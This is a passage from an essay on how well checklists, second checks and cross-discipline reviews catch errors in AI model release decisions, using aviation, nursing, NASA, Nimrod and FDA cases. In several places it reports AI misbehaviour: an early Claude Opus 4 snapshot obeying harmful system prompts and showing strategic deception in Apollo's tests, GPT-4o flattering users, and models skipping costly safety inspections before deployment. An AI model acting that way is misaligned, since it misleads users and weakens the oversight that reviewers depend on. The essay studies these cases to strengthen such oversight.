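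Independent checks should be easier to arrange in a three-week release review than in nursing, because looking up a snapshot in a log can wait until the next morning, while a child in pain should not have to wait for a second nurse. Nobody has measured whether reviewers would keep to these checks.

### Calculating the effect of dependence

Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) gave engineers who assess nuclear plants a way to estimate how often two people will both miss an error. It defines two tasks as independent if the chance of failing at one is the same whether or not someone has failed at the other. *Dependence* here means how much more likely a second checker is to miss an error because the first one missed it.

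The handbook divides dependence into five levels. Let *N* be the chance that the second checker misses an error when the first checker's result has no bearing on theirs. The standard equations give the chance that the second checker misses an error the first has missed. The right-hand columns apply these equations to the 2026 trial, with *N* set to 0.337 because single checks missed 33.7% of errors. They assume that both checkers are equally good.

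| Dependence | Chance that the second checker also misses | With *N* = 0.337 | Errors the pair should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 33.7% | 88.6% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 37.0% | 87.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 43.2% | 85.5% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 66.3% |

With zero dependence, 11.4% of errors (0.337 × 0.337) get past both nurses, so the pair finds 88.6%. The three middle equations add to *N* a twentieth, a seventh or a half of the difference between *N* and 1.

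Dependence increases the chance of a shared miss by the largest factor when the checkers are good, as with the pilot's flow and checklist described earlier. If two checkers each miss 1 error in 100, a shared miss is about 6 times as likely under low dependence as multiplying their miss rates would suggest, and about 50 times as likely under high dependence.

Swain and Guttmann considered zero dependence between a worker and a checker "most unusual". They advise choosing a higher level of dependence when the two tasks are close together in time or place, or when the two people have similar training, status and responsibilities. An analyst who is unsure between two levels should choose the higher. They stress that the levels rest on judgement and that real data should replace them where available.

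They illustrate the levels with a person checking a tax return. If the checker immediately adds up a column again in the same direction, the second sum has high dependence on the first. Adding from the bottom up reduces the dependence to low, but some remains because the checker may misread a 3 as an 8 in either direction. After 24 hours the checker will probably have forgotten the arithmetic, so a fresh calculation has essentially zero dependence. But if the checker misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, they will probably misunderstand it again the next day, and dependence is high or complete.

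The same applies to Alder's safeguards report. An engineer who rereads it the next day may well catch a slip in the 0.6% calculation. But if the engineer wrongly believes that partial answers to harmful requests count as refusals, neither rereading the report nor asking a colleague who learned the scoring rule from that engineer will catch the error.

A fault in a shared tool can make several checks wrong at once. In another of the handbook's examples, a technician calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment. If the technician made mistakes independently, at a rate of 1 in 100 for each instrument, all three would be wrong only once in a million jobs. But the technician may also set up the test equipment incorrectly 1 time in 100, which would make all three wrong unless the technician noticed. The handbook estimates a 90% chance that the technician would become suspicious on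 finding that the second instrument also needed adjusting. All three would then be wrong once in 1,000 jobs, a thousand times as often as if the mistakes were independent. Three safeguard tests that share a faulty scorer could all be wrong for the same reason.

### What the trial's numbers can and cannot show

In the 2026 trial, pairs found 77.7% of errors, almost exactly what the equations predict for high dependence. But the researchers did not estimate dependence, and at least two other explanations fit the figure equally well.

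One factor is reduced effort. If each nurse found 53% of errors when working in a pair, instead of the 66% nurses found alone, and the two nurses' misses were unrelated, the pair would still find 78%.

Two checkers can also miss the same errors because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose a nurse working alone finds 99% of the easier half of the errors and 33% of the harder half, or 66% overall. Two nurses who never influence each other would find nearly all of the easier errors and 55% of the harder ones, or 78% overall. Keeping them further apart would not help, because their misses coincide on errors that both find difficult.

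If reviewers influence one another, the release team can hide the first result from the second reviewer. If they put in less effort when they work in pairs, the team can ask each to submit their own findings. If both find the same errors hard to catch, the team needs a checker with different tools or training, perhaps from another profession.

The experienced nurses came closer to full independence. When checking alone, they missed 36.8% of errors, so pairs would be expected to find 86.5% with zero dependence, 83.1% with moderate dependence and 74.8% with high dependence. The pairs found 82.5%, with a confidence interval from 77.0% to 86.8%. This interval includes 86.5%, so full independence is possible for this group, but the comparison is approximate because the single-check rate is also uncertain.

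Among less experienced nurses, pairs found 67.0% of errors and single nurses found 73.0%. The equations can't account for this drop, because even with complete dependence, two equally good checkers would find as many errors as one. Reduced effort could explain it, since each nurse would then find fewer errors than they would alone. The difference could also be chance, because the confidence interval for the pairs, 57.3% to 75.4%, includes 73.0%.

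Reduced effort by the first nurse would probably not fully explain the drop. If nurses found 26% more errors alone than as first checkers, those who found 73% alone would have found roughly 58% as first checkers. The total was only 67%, so the second nurse must have caught about a fifth of the errors the first missed. An equally good, independent second nurse would have caught 58% of them. These figures mix adjusted and unadjusted results, so they are a rough guide at best. They suggest that, if the drop was real, the second nurse was also making less effort or missing the same errors as the first.

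### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and putting the versions' answers to a vote. It seemed reasonable to expect that teams working apart would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on one million test inputs.

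The individual programs were very reliable, but two or more of them failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated. The programmers had worked separately, so copying does not explain the overlap. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes in the same places, as in the example of easy and hard medication errors.

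The experiment used one problem and student programmers, so the amount of overlap may differ elsewhere. Many failures affected only one program, so a second version can still help, but the results show that working separately is not enough to justify multiplying people's error rates. If two Alder engineers write separate programs to search for reasoning in the graders' input, both may forget the same unusual file format. They would be less likely to fail together if one searched the files and the other compared the scores of answers with different reasoning, because the two methods have different weaknesses.

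### AI models as checkers

A developer could also use a language model for the second check. A model can read all 2,000 of Alder's answers in the time a person takes to read a few, and it does not get bored. But the two models may have been trained on much of the same text, and the checking model may have the same gaps as the one it is checking.

Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

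*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend, in which models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Having Alder's predecessor grade Alder would therefore be a poor second check. A model from another company is probably better, but these results give little reason to treat its errors as unrelated to Alder's.

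Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and mostly tested them on questions with known answers. The overlap in their errors could be larger or smaller when models check a server log or a safety report. People make different mistakes from models, so a person and a model may have fewer errors in common than two models do. That advantage shrinks if the person reads the model's verdict first, because the verdict then influences the person's check.

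A model also has to look at the evidence before it can find anything. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether models do this when they have a choice. Each model had to decide whether to deploy an invented system in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity. It could deploy immediately or inspect safety evidence first, sometimes with a penalty for inspecting. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and a cancelled deployment scored zero. Tafveez built 900 scenarios by varying the likelihood and severity of a problem, the penalty for inspecting, and how the prompt presented the evidence, then ran each model through every scenario five times.

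When the prompt offered a named safety report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%. The severity of the possible problem made a large difference. For example, o3 inspected the report in 15% of runs when the possible harm was negligible and in 89% when it was high. The likelihood of a problem mattered much less, as raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points.

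Judging by the scoring rules, likelihood should have mattered more. If every problem would cause a failure and a model cancels the deployment whenever it finds one, inspection saves 150 points multiplied by the chance of a problem, which is 15 points at 10% and 105 points at 70%. A model trying to maximize its score would accept an inspection fee of 10 points but not 30 at the lower likelihood, and even the study's largest fee, 60 points, at the higher one. This calculation exaggerates the benefit in scenarios where the problems were negligible. Even so, the models nearly always explained their decisions in terms of expected gains and losses, and they gave likelihood more weight in those explanations than in their choices.

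In a separate experiment on 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected the evidence when doing so was free and carried no further obligations. When inspection cost 60 points, the rate fell to 72% for Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3. Tafveez chose these scenarios partly because models had been inclined to skip inspection in them, so the rates are not typical. They still illustrate how much a second checker's contribution depends on whether both checkers skip the same scenarios. If Sonnet 4.6 and o3 skipped scenarios independently of each other, at least one of them would inspect 44% of the time. If o3 inspected only scenarios that Sonnet also inspected, the figure would stay at 32%.

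Tafveez found that once the models had seen a serious problem, they halted the deployment in 88% to 100% of the cases that called for it, depending on the model. The scenarios were artificial, and a model with clear instructions to open every log might behave differently from one that loses points for looking. A developer can also remove the choice of whether to look, using software that shows the model the server log and the saved answers before it gives a verdict, and rejects any verdict that does not quote the snapshot identifier from the log.

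Alder's developer could measure how much a model adds to a human reviewer by planting errors in a copy of the review files. Suppose it plants 100 errors, and the person misses 30 while the model misses 20. If their misses were unrelated, they would miss about 6 of the same errors and together find about 94. If they miss 15 of the same errors, they find only 85, because the model has missed half of what the person missed. The person and the model must work separately for this comparison, and the developer should record each one's findings before combining them. In a real review, they may together find less than 85% of the errors, since the hardest errors to find are often ones that nobody would think to plant.

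## Cross-checks by people from other disciplines

Alder's developer can plant only the errors that its own staff have imagined, and a reviewer from another field may notice others. For example, Alder gave 12 harmful answers to 2,000 requests, or 0.6%, against the framework's limit of 1%. A second engineer would recount and get the same total, but a statistician would probably ask what the 2,000 requests represent. If they are a random sample of what attackers might send, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to just over 1% (a 95% confidence interval). Alder passes the test as written, but its true rate may be above the limit. The statistician might also ask which 12 requests failed in each run. If the same 12 failed both times, it would strengthen the suspicion that the second run went to snapshot A.

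A *cross-check by another discipline* is a check by someone whose training, methods and responsibilities differ from those of the people who did the work. A statistician, for example, brings different assumptions and methods. Other specialists bring different data, such as pilot users' conversations read by a clinician or traffic logs read by a network engineer. Reviewers may also have different loyalties, since they are not defending their own work and may not share the team's deadline. A reviewer need not differ from the team in all these ways. An outside consultant may have skills unfamiliar to the team and still depend on it for the next contract.

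### Audits and red teams

An auditor checks whether people followed the process. For Alder, an auditor would confirm that the safeguards team ran the test in the manual and that the right person signed the result, but the test could still be useless. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), an English judge who had led an inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft, complains that auditors of safety cases tend to examine the process and neglect the substance. He quotes a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that audits "tended to chase paper trails". The inspector thought auditors might lack the skill to go further, or might believe that nobody expected them to.

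A red team tries to make the model fail. That works well for anything an attacker would try, but GPT-4o flattered its users without any attacker. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends *open-ended* red-teaming, in which testers can look beyond the known categories of risk. Its example is a model that can take in very long documents. Such a model may become dangerous once a user gives it the relevant material, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. With the right specialists, this kind of red-teaming comes close to a cross-check. However, red teams mostly examine the model, while a cross-checker can also question the reasoning around it, such as whether 1% was a sensible limit.

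### The argument in four premises

The case for cross-checks rests on four premises:

1. People from different disciplines make different mistakes.
2. Each reviewer sees the evidence that their discipline needs.
3. The people who decide hear what the reviewer found and understand it.
4. Someone can stop the release because of it.

A cross-check catches an error only if all four premises hold. If each premise held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones did, the check would catch 41% of errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Most of the evidence comes from case histories written after something went wrong. They can show how a premise fails but give little idea of how often cross-checks succeed, because there is no inquiry when a specialist rightly postpones a launch.

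### Different mistakes

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, where rubber O-rings failed to seal in the cold. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching because cold rubber seals poorly. The discussion included earlier flights on which hot gas had damaged the O-rings, but this had happened on warm days as well as cold ones, so the link with temperature looked weak.

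The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights to the comparison. O-rings had been damaged on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. Statisticians learn early to ask about omitted cases. Using data from before the accident, three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), estimated in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* that the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature at launch, and about 2% at 60°F. But they knew what had happened, and a statistician who joined the argument that evening might not have asked for the right data in time.

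A different method can also expose an error that the people who made it would not think to look for. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, describes early snapshots of the model that obeyed harmful *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a business customer gives a model. In simulations, a snapshot set up as a shopping assistant for illegal markets tried to buy fentanyl and stolen identities. While investigating this, staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. Training runs normally when one dataset is missing, so an engineer watching for crashes or odd numbers could easily have missed the omission, but the behaviour tests revealed its effect.

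Anthropic does not think the missing dataset was the only cause, and it needed several changes to its training methods to fix the behaviour. It does not name the staff who found the mistake, so they may have come from the same discipline as those who made it. The case is therefore better evidence for checking with a second method than for bringing in people from other disciplines. A checklist could have caught the omission sooner and with less work, by comparing the datasets the team had planned to use with those it had loaded.

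The same assessment found a stranger fault, which no list of planned datasets would have caught. An early snapshot of the model sometimes mentioned details from fictional scenarios that Anthropic had written for a research paper. About 150,000 transcripts from that paper had entered the training data without the instructions that explained the fiction. Anthropic largely removed this behavior, but it can no longer rely on tests related to that paper for this model.

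Two checks that look different can share a weakness. OpenAI trained the flattering version of GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then tried it on a small number of users and judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating. OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to please people would be likely to do well in that trial. A psychologist might instead have measured whether users made worse decisions after a week of conversations, a result that flattery would not improve.

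### Access to the evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives its reviewers an unusual amount of evidence. When a company applies to sell a new drug, physicians, statisticians, chemists, pharmacologists and toxicologists each review the application. The statisticians receive each patient's data as well as the company's summary. They can rerun the company's analysis, try others, and check whether the result depends on choices such as how to count patients who dropped out.

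The case of celecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis, shows why reviewers need the full data. In 2000 a medical journal published results suggesting that celecoxib caused fewer ulcers and ulcer complications over six months than two older painkillers, and the company wanted a milder warning on the label. A reviewer who had only the article could have checked every calculation in it and found nothing wrong. But the patients had taken the drugs for longer than six months, and the FDA's reviewers had the rest of the data. Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe (2002), in *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?*, point out that almost all the ulcer complications in the later months were in patients taking celecoxib. The FDA kept the warning about stomach bleeding.

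Even patient-level data come from the company's own trials. If a clinic recorded a patient's symptoms wrongly, reanalysis will repeat the mistake. The FDA therefore also sends inspectors to compare the data with records at some trial sites. For Alder, the equivalent would be to give the statistician all 2,000 saved answers and have someone else confirm in the server log that they came from snapshot B.

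Access helps only if the reviewer uses it. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Haddon-Cave's inquiry, concentrated on the safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on it, a Ministry of Defence project team managed the work, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

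BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed Nimrod XV230 was in both groups. According to the inquiry's executive summary, which a training company reproduces as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, then signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. Someone with no knowledge of fuel systems could have noticed that so many entries were unfinished. The project team later rated the fire hazard "tolerable".

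None of the aircrew or engineers at the Nimrods' base had helped to write the safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that very few knew it existed. They had the most useful knowledge because they worked with the ageing aircraft every day, while the safety case relied heavily on design documents that were decades old. Many people across the organisations involved also believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so QinetiQ might have been too forgiving even if it had read the safety case carefully.

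Reviewers can also lose access to data years before a decision. An agency that buys a service and has little data of its own can do little more than check the seller's argument. Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024, and five of its thrusters failed as it approached. NASA's investigators, whose report was published in February 2026, traced the trouble partly to a "hands-off approach" early in the programme, which left NASA with too little data and knowledge about the spacecraft, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). The thrusters had had problems on both earlier flights, which carried no crew, and tests before the first flight had shown that they might exceed their certified temperature range. NASA accepted the risk without resolving the question.

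### Being heard

About two weeks before a launch, NASA holds a *flight readiness review*, where managers, contractors and specialists present open problems and certify that their part is ready. Challenger had its review before the forecast turned cold, so Thiokol's engineers raised their objection to launching in a telephone conference the evening before the launch. At first the company advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, objected strongly, and one asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April.

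Thiokol's managers then asked for a break. One of them told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation without asking the engineers to agree. The engineers had stated their objection plainly, but the commission found that the senior NASA officials who made the final decision, two levels up, never learned of the original recommendation or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch.

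The burden of proof had also shifted. Thiokol's vice president for engineering testified that in earlier reviews the company had to show it was ready to fly, but that night it seemed to have to prove that it was not. In 2024, some people who debated whether Starliner should bring its astronauts home felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Specialists who give an early warning seldom have proof, so this burden is hard for them to meet.

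The Starliner investigators conducted 66 interviews for their work on organisational problems. One person described opposing the optimists as "pushing a rock uphill", and others recalled shouting in meetings. The managers published no agenda, so people attended every meeting in case it decided how the crew would come home. Crew safety was still the main subject throughout, and the cautious side won. NASA returned the capsule empty and brought the astronauts back on another spacecraft. During the capsule's descent, another thruster failed in the crew module, leaving only one for that direction of control. If that one had also failed, a crew would have died. The interviewees already knew the outcome, which may have affected their memory of who was reasonable. Still, the decision would have been more secure if it had depended less on the objectors' persistence.

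A group can overlook what a specialist knows even when nobody silences them. In many psychology experiments, each member of a group holds some facts that the others lack, and the group can find the best answer only by pooling them. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 of these studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups spent far more time on facts that everyone already knew than on facts that only some members had, and they were about eight times less likely to find the answer than groups whose members all had every fact. Most participants were not experts invited for their knowledge, so a release meeting may do better. A release lead can ask each discipline for a written finding before the meeting and read them all out.

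According to OpenAI, the testers whose unease about GPT-4o went unheeded were experienced model designers. They therefore came from much the same discipline as the model's builders, though they used the model by hand while others relied on scores. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and none had explicitly flagged sycophancy. Vague warnings are easy to override, and a researcher who studies emotional reliance might have been able to explain how the behaviour could hurt someone.

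OpenAI later promised to block launches over behaviour problems, including those raised by qualitative signals like these, but it did not specify how much unease would be enough to block one. If one tester's discomfort could block any launch, few would go ahead. A developer could record what each tester said before every release and what happened afterwards, including when the release went well. After a dozen launches, it would have some idea which testers' unease to take seriously.

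### The power to stop

The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 led NASA to set up separate *technical authorities* for engineering, safety and crew health. They are funded separately from the programmes they check and can take disagreements to the head of the agency. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both voted "no-go" at the flight readiness review for the shuttle Discovery because they were worried about foam breaking off the fuel tank, which had caused the loss of Columbia. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

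Unlike the officials who launched Challenger, Griffin knew about the objections and had to answer them, though one safe flight does not prove that he was right. The two officers had a strong say but no veto, which may be reasonable when a launch carries many small risks and some specialist is always worried. NASA had its technical authorities throughout the Starliner episode, so this arrangement is not sufficient by itself.

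In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although its own statistical reviewer had found the evidence inadequate. One of the two main trials appeared to show a benefit and the other did not. The agency's clinical reviewers had viewed the same data more favourably. When the FDA asked eleven outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten said no and one was uncertain. The agency instead based its approval on the drug's effect on protein deposits in the brain. Separate written reviews made the disagreement visible, but the officials in charge still had to decide which discipline's judgment to accept.

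Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and advised against deploying it inside or outside the company. Anthropic writes that the findings largely matched its own. It attributes them mostly to the snapshot being too willing to follow harmful instructions, a problem Anthropic had not yet corrected, and notes that Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost" in most of the tests.

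Anthropic released the model after its own tests indicated that it had fixed the problem. It has no results from Apollo's tests on the final version. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated tests, it believes the released model behaves roughly like others already in use. That may well be true, but an in-house check replaced an outside one for the version that mattered most. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Apollo's advice. A developer could go further by giving the outside tester the final snapshot and committing in writing to wait for the result before release.

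### Delay

Cross-checks take time. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, while Alder's reviewers have 15 working days. Technical teams on Starliner complained that they had too little time to evaluate the data, which made their meetings unproductive.

Specialists can do much of their work early. Campos and colleagues propose that developers model the risks and set their thresholds before training ends, leaving only measurement and open-ended red-teaming for the last stage. Alder's statistician could decide weeks ahead how many requests the test needs and how to treat partial answers, and by day 13 would only have to look at the results.

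Repeated short delays cause problems of their own. For 41 months of the five years before its crewed flight, Starliner was within six months of a planned launch, because the date kept slipping a little at a time. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, cited "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" after more than 30 launch attempts, according to Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026). A release lead who expects a specialist to need three weeks should probably move the date by three weeks in one step, because people will never start the longer analysis if the date moves one day at a time.

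### Diluted responsibility

Each extra signatory can make the others feel safer, as with the nurses who checked less carefully when a colleague was going to check next. Haddon-Cave criticises BAE Systems, the project team and QinetiQ, which all had some responsibility for the Nimrod's safety case.

Several proposals put one person in charge of each risk. Campos and colleagues call this person the *risk owner*, and also propose an audit function that is isolated from peer pressure and can challenge decisions. The British government accepted 80 of the Nimrod inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new structure of "duty holders", according to Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009). The government also set up the Military Aviation Authority, which DE&S, the defence ministry's procurement organisation, describes as providing independent regulation and oversight.

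As with answers on a checklist, a specific statement such as "I recalculated the failure rate on day 13" is harder for a reviewer to sign blindly than a general one such as "I have reviewed the safety report".

People also need to know who decides. NASA (2026) eventually gave the Starliner flight its most serious accident classification because of what could have happened. A member of the agency's safety advisory panel thinks that formally classifying the flight soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew came home.

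### Specialists who cannot judge each other's evidence

A release lead with a software background may not be able to tell whether a virologist's concern is serious. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers could describe the soot found behind the O-rings after a cold flight, but they could not say how likely a failure was. Their listeners discounted the evidence because they could not judge how serious it was.

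Haddon-Cave wants safety cases to be shorter and plainer. He criticises those that bury the worst hazards among trivial ones, and has seen diagrams of safety arguments that were yards long and impressed people by their complexity. He would rename safety cases "risk cases", so that writers start by asking what could go wrong. He also repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but lack people who can challenge one.

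Haddon-Cave wanted the armed services to write their own safety cases, with a major role for aircrew and maintainers, because the consultants who usually wrote them often knew little about the equipment. He also wanted an independent authority to oversee the result. These remedies are compatible if the people who know the system write the case and people who do not depend on it decide whether it is good enough. For an AI model, that would mean having the developer's engineers write the first draft and giving outsiders the time and data to look for flaws in it.

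Campos and colleagues propose translating specialist results into a common scale. For example, a developer could ask cybersecurity experts which tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. The release lead would then see a change in risk instead of an unfamiliar test score, and could compare it with the risk from biology. The estimate would still rest on the experts' judgement, and a single number can look more certain than the opinions behind it, so it would help to show how far the experts disagreed.

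The release lead could also ask a second virologist to review the first one's concern. Their judgments may not be independent, since both may have learned the same assumptions. But the second virologist can tell the lead whether most people in the field would share the concern, which a software engineer can't.

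## What carries over from short operations to a release decision

Pilots and nurses use checklists and second checks for work that takes minutes. A developer that borrows them for a release review relies on an argument with three premises:

1. Release reviews fail partly because people skip steps or confirm things that are false.
2. Checklists and second checks reduce both kinds of error.
3. The conditions that make them work in short operations also hold in a release review.

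Individual cases show that people do make such errors. Someone left a dataset out of Claude Opus 4's training, and a security firm tested Meta's model in an environment that wrongly had internet access. But nobody has counted how many reviews fail because of such errors and how many fail because of poor judgement. Reviews of ordinary software give a rough idea. *Architecture and Production Readiness Reviews in Practice* (Cusick, 2013) describes reviews at the information company Wolters Kluwer, where specialists go through a checklist before new software goes live. They reviewed 55 releases in the first half of 2012 and called a meeting about 10 of them. In one case nobody had reviewed the database code, and in another nobody had written the scripts for undoing the release. Both are omissions, but a checklist is more likely to reveal a missing step than a bad decision.

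The evidence that checklists and second checks reduce such errors is stronger for omissions than for false confirmations. Operating-room teams missed far fewer steps in simulated crises when they read from a checklist. Two nurses checking independently found more errors than one. But pilots often answered checklist items without looking, and compulsory double checks in a Sydney hospital made little measurable difference.

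The third premise is the most doubtful, because a model release differs from a take-off or a drug dose in several ways.

### Three settings compared

| | Take-off check | Drug dose | Model release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A minute or two | A few minutes | Days to weeks |
| Repetition | Up to ten times a day | Many times a shift | Every few months |
| Observing an item | Mostly switches and gauges in view | Label and syringe in view, but the right dose may need a calculation | Some items are in logs, others are inferences from tests |
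| What counts as correct | The manual gives the setting | The prescription gives the dose | Specialists may dispute the test or the threshold |
| Feedback on an error | Within minutes, if it has any effect | Hours, or never | Days to months, or never |
| Pressure to proceed | Departure time | Patients waiting | Competitors, customers and the cost of delay |
| Reversibility | Easy to stop before the take-off run, hard afterwards | Nobody can take the dose back, though some drugs have antidotes | The developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but not published weights or harm already done |

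A flight crew can run through a whole checklist at one pause, with everyone present. A three-week review has no such moment, and staff may pass work to colleagues partway through, so a developer needs several short checklists, each with its own date and owner. Wolters Kluwer holds an early, non-binding review, where developers learn what they will have to prepare, and a late one that can block the release. *HPI for Knowledge Workers* (Petrowski, Ramsey and colleagues, 2022), a guide to "human performance improvement" for staff at US nuclear laboratories and similar sites, recommends that people hand over unfinished work face to face and keep a log of its status and problems.

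Items on a cockpit card can be terse because pilots practice them daily. Software reviewers can gain similar experience. According to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, one engineer took 350 launches through a checklist in three and a half years. An AI developer that releases a model every three months would have only 14 releases in that time, so its checklist needs fuller instructions, and its staff need to rehearse the steps that come up only at release. Staff get far more practice at tests that they also run on internal snapshots, so those items can stay brief.

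Pilots can read a flap setting off a gauge, and an Alder reviewer can look up the number of harmful answers just as directly. But the reviewer has no direct way to check whether the 2,000 requests resemble what attackers will try. For questions like this, Petrowski and colleagues recommend writing down the assumption, the reasons for it, how certain it is and the worst that could happen if it were wrong. The team then has to settle every open assumption before it delivers the work.

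Many checklists print the correct response beside each item. A developer cannot always do this, because scientists have no stable consensus about frontier AI, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The developer's specialists can still decide the threshold and the scoring rule in advance, as Alder's statistician could, and record any remaining disagreement.

People improve a checklist by learning from their mistakes, but engineers may not learn of theirs for years. Petrowski and colleagues quote a study of incidents at US nuclear facilities that found four latent failures, meaning errors that lay undetected, for every active one. They advise asking beforehand how anyone would discover a mistake before it did harm. A weekly count of harmful answers after release might reveal mistakes in Alder's safeguards, but somebody would have to set up the count before release.

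All three settings involve pressure to go ahead, but a release can follow months of planning and have a public date. An airline captain both calls for the checklist and decides when to take off. Giving one person both jobs is riskier when that person has so much to lose from a delay. Google had reliability engineers review launches, and they had an incentive to put reliability first. A stop rule also helps, because the release lead then has to justify an exception instead of the reviewer having to justify a delay.

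Unlike a take-off, a release can be gradual. Google typically installs new server software on a few machines, watches them, and then extends it to one data centre and finally to the rest. If the software malfunctions, automatic tools restore the old version. Reviewers therefore do not have to find every fault beforehand. But a gradual release reveals only the faults that show up early. If a model gives dangerous help in one conversation in a million, a trial of 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including such a case, and someone still has to notice it.

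The third premise therefore holds for part of the review. Checks of which snapshot the team tested, whether the test environment could reach the internet and whether anyone ran the behaviour tests are similar to cockpit items, so the same design rules should work for them. Items that depend on judgement need substitutes like those above, but nobody has tested such substitutes on model releases.

### How long a checked item stays true

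A flap setting that the crew confirm while taxiing has to stay correct for a few minutes. Alder's reviewers may rely on a test result for two weeks before the release and for months afterwards, and something the result depends on will probably change in that time. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier model's capabilities depend partly on how people prompt it and which tools it can use. Which results become outdated depends on what changed.

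| Change to Alder | Capability tests | Safeguard tests | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training, producing snapshot B | Lapse | Lapse | Check where the new file is stored |
| A less strict classifier | Still valid, if run without safeguards | Lapse | Still valid |
| A new tool, such as a web browser | Lapse | Lapse | Still valid, unless the tool can reach the storage |

Snapshot B appears on day 12, with three days left. The safeguards team might try to save time by sending B only 200 of the 2,000 requests. Suppose B's true failure rate is 2%, twice the limit. It would pass the shorter test, which allows two harmful answers, almost a quarter of the time, but it would pass the full test less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the team cannot fit in the full test, the release lead should move the date or go back to snapshot A.

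Unrecorded changes are harder to deal with. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, uses a checklist called an operational readiness review (ORR). AWS's *Creating ORR guidance from an incident* gives an example in which a team kept its system's settings in a template file. Someone gave the servers extra database permissions by hand, with approval, but did not add them to the template. The service ran normally for months. Then the team updated the template for a new feature, and the update removed the extra permissions.

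The team had tested the update first, but servers in the test environment had full permissions, so the test could not reveal the loss. Going back to the last working template did not help, because it had never contained the permissions. Similarly, if Alder's release went badly, engineers might restore snapshot A without realising that a colleague had since adjusted the classifier to suit B. Customers would then be using an untested combination.

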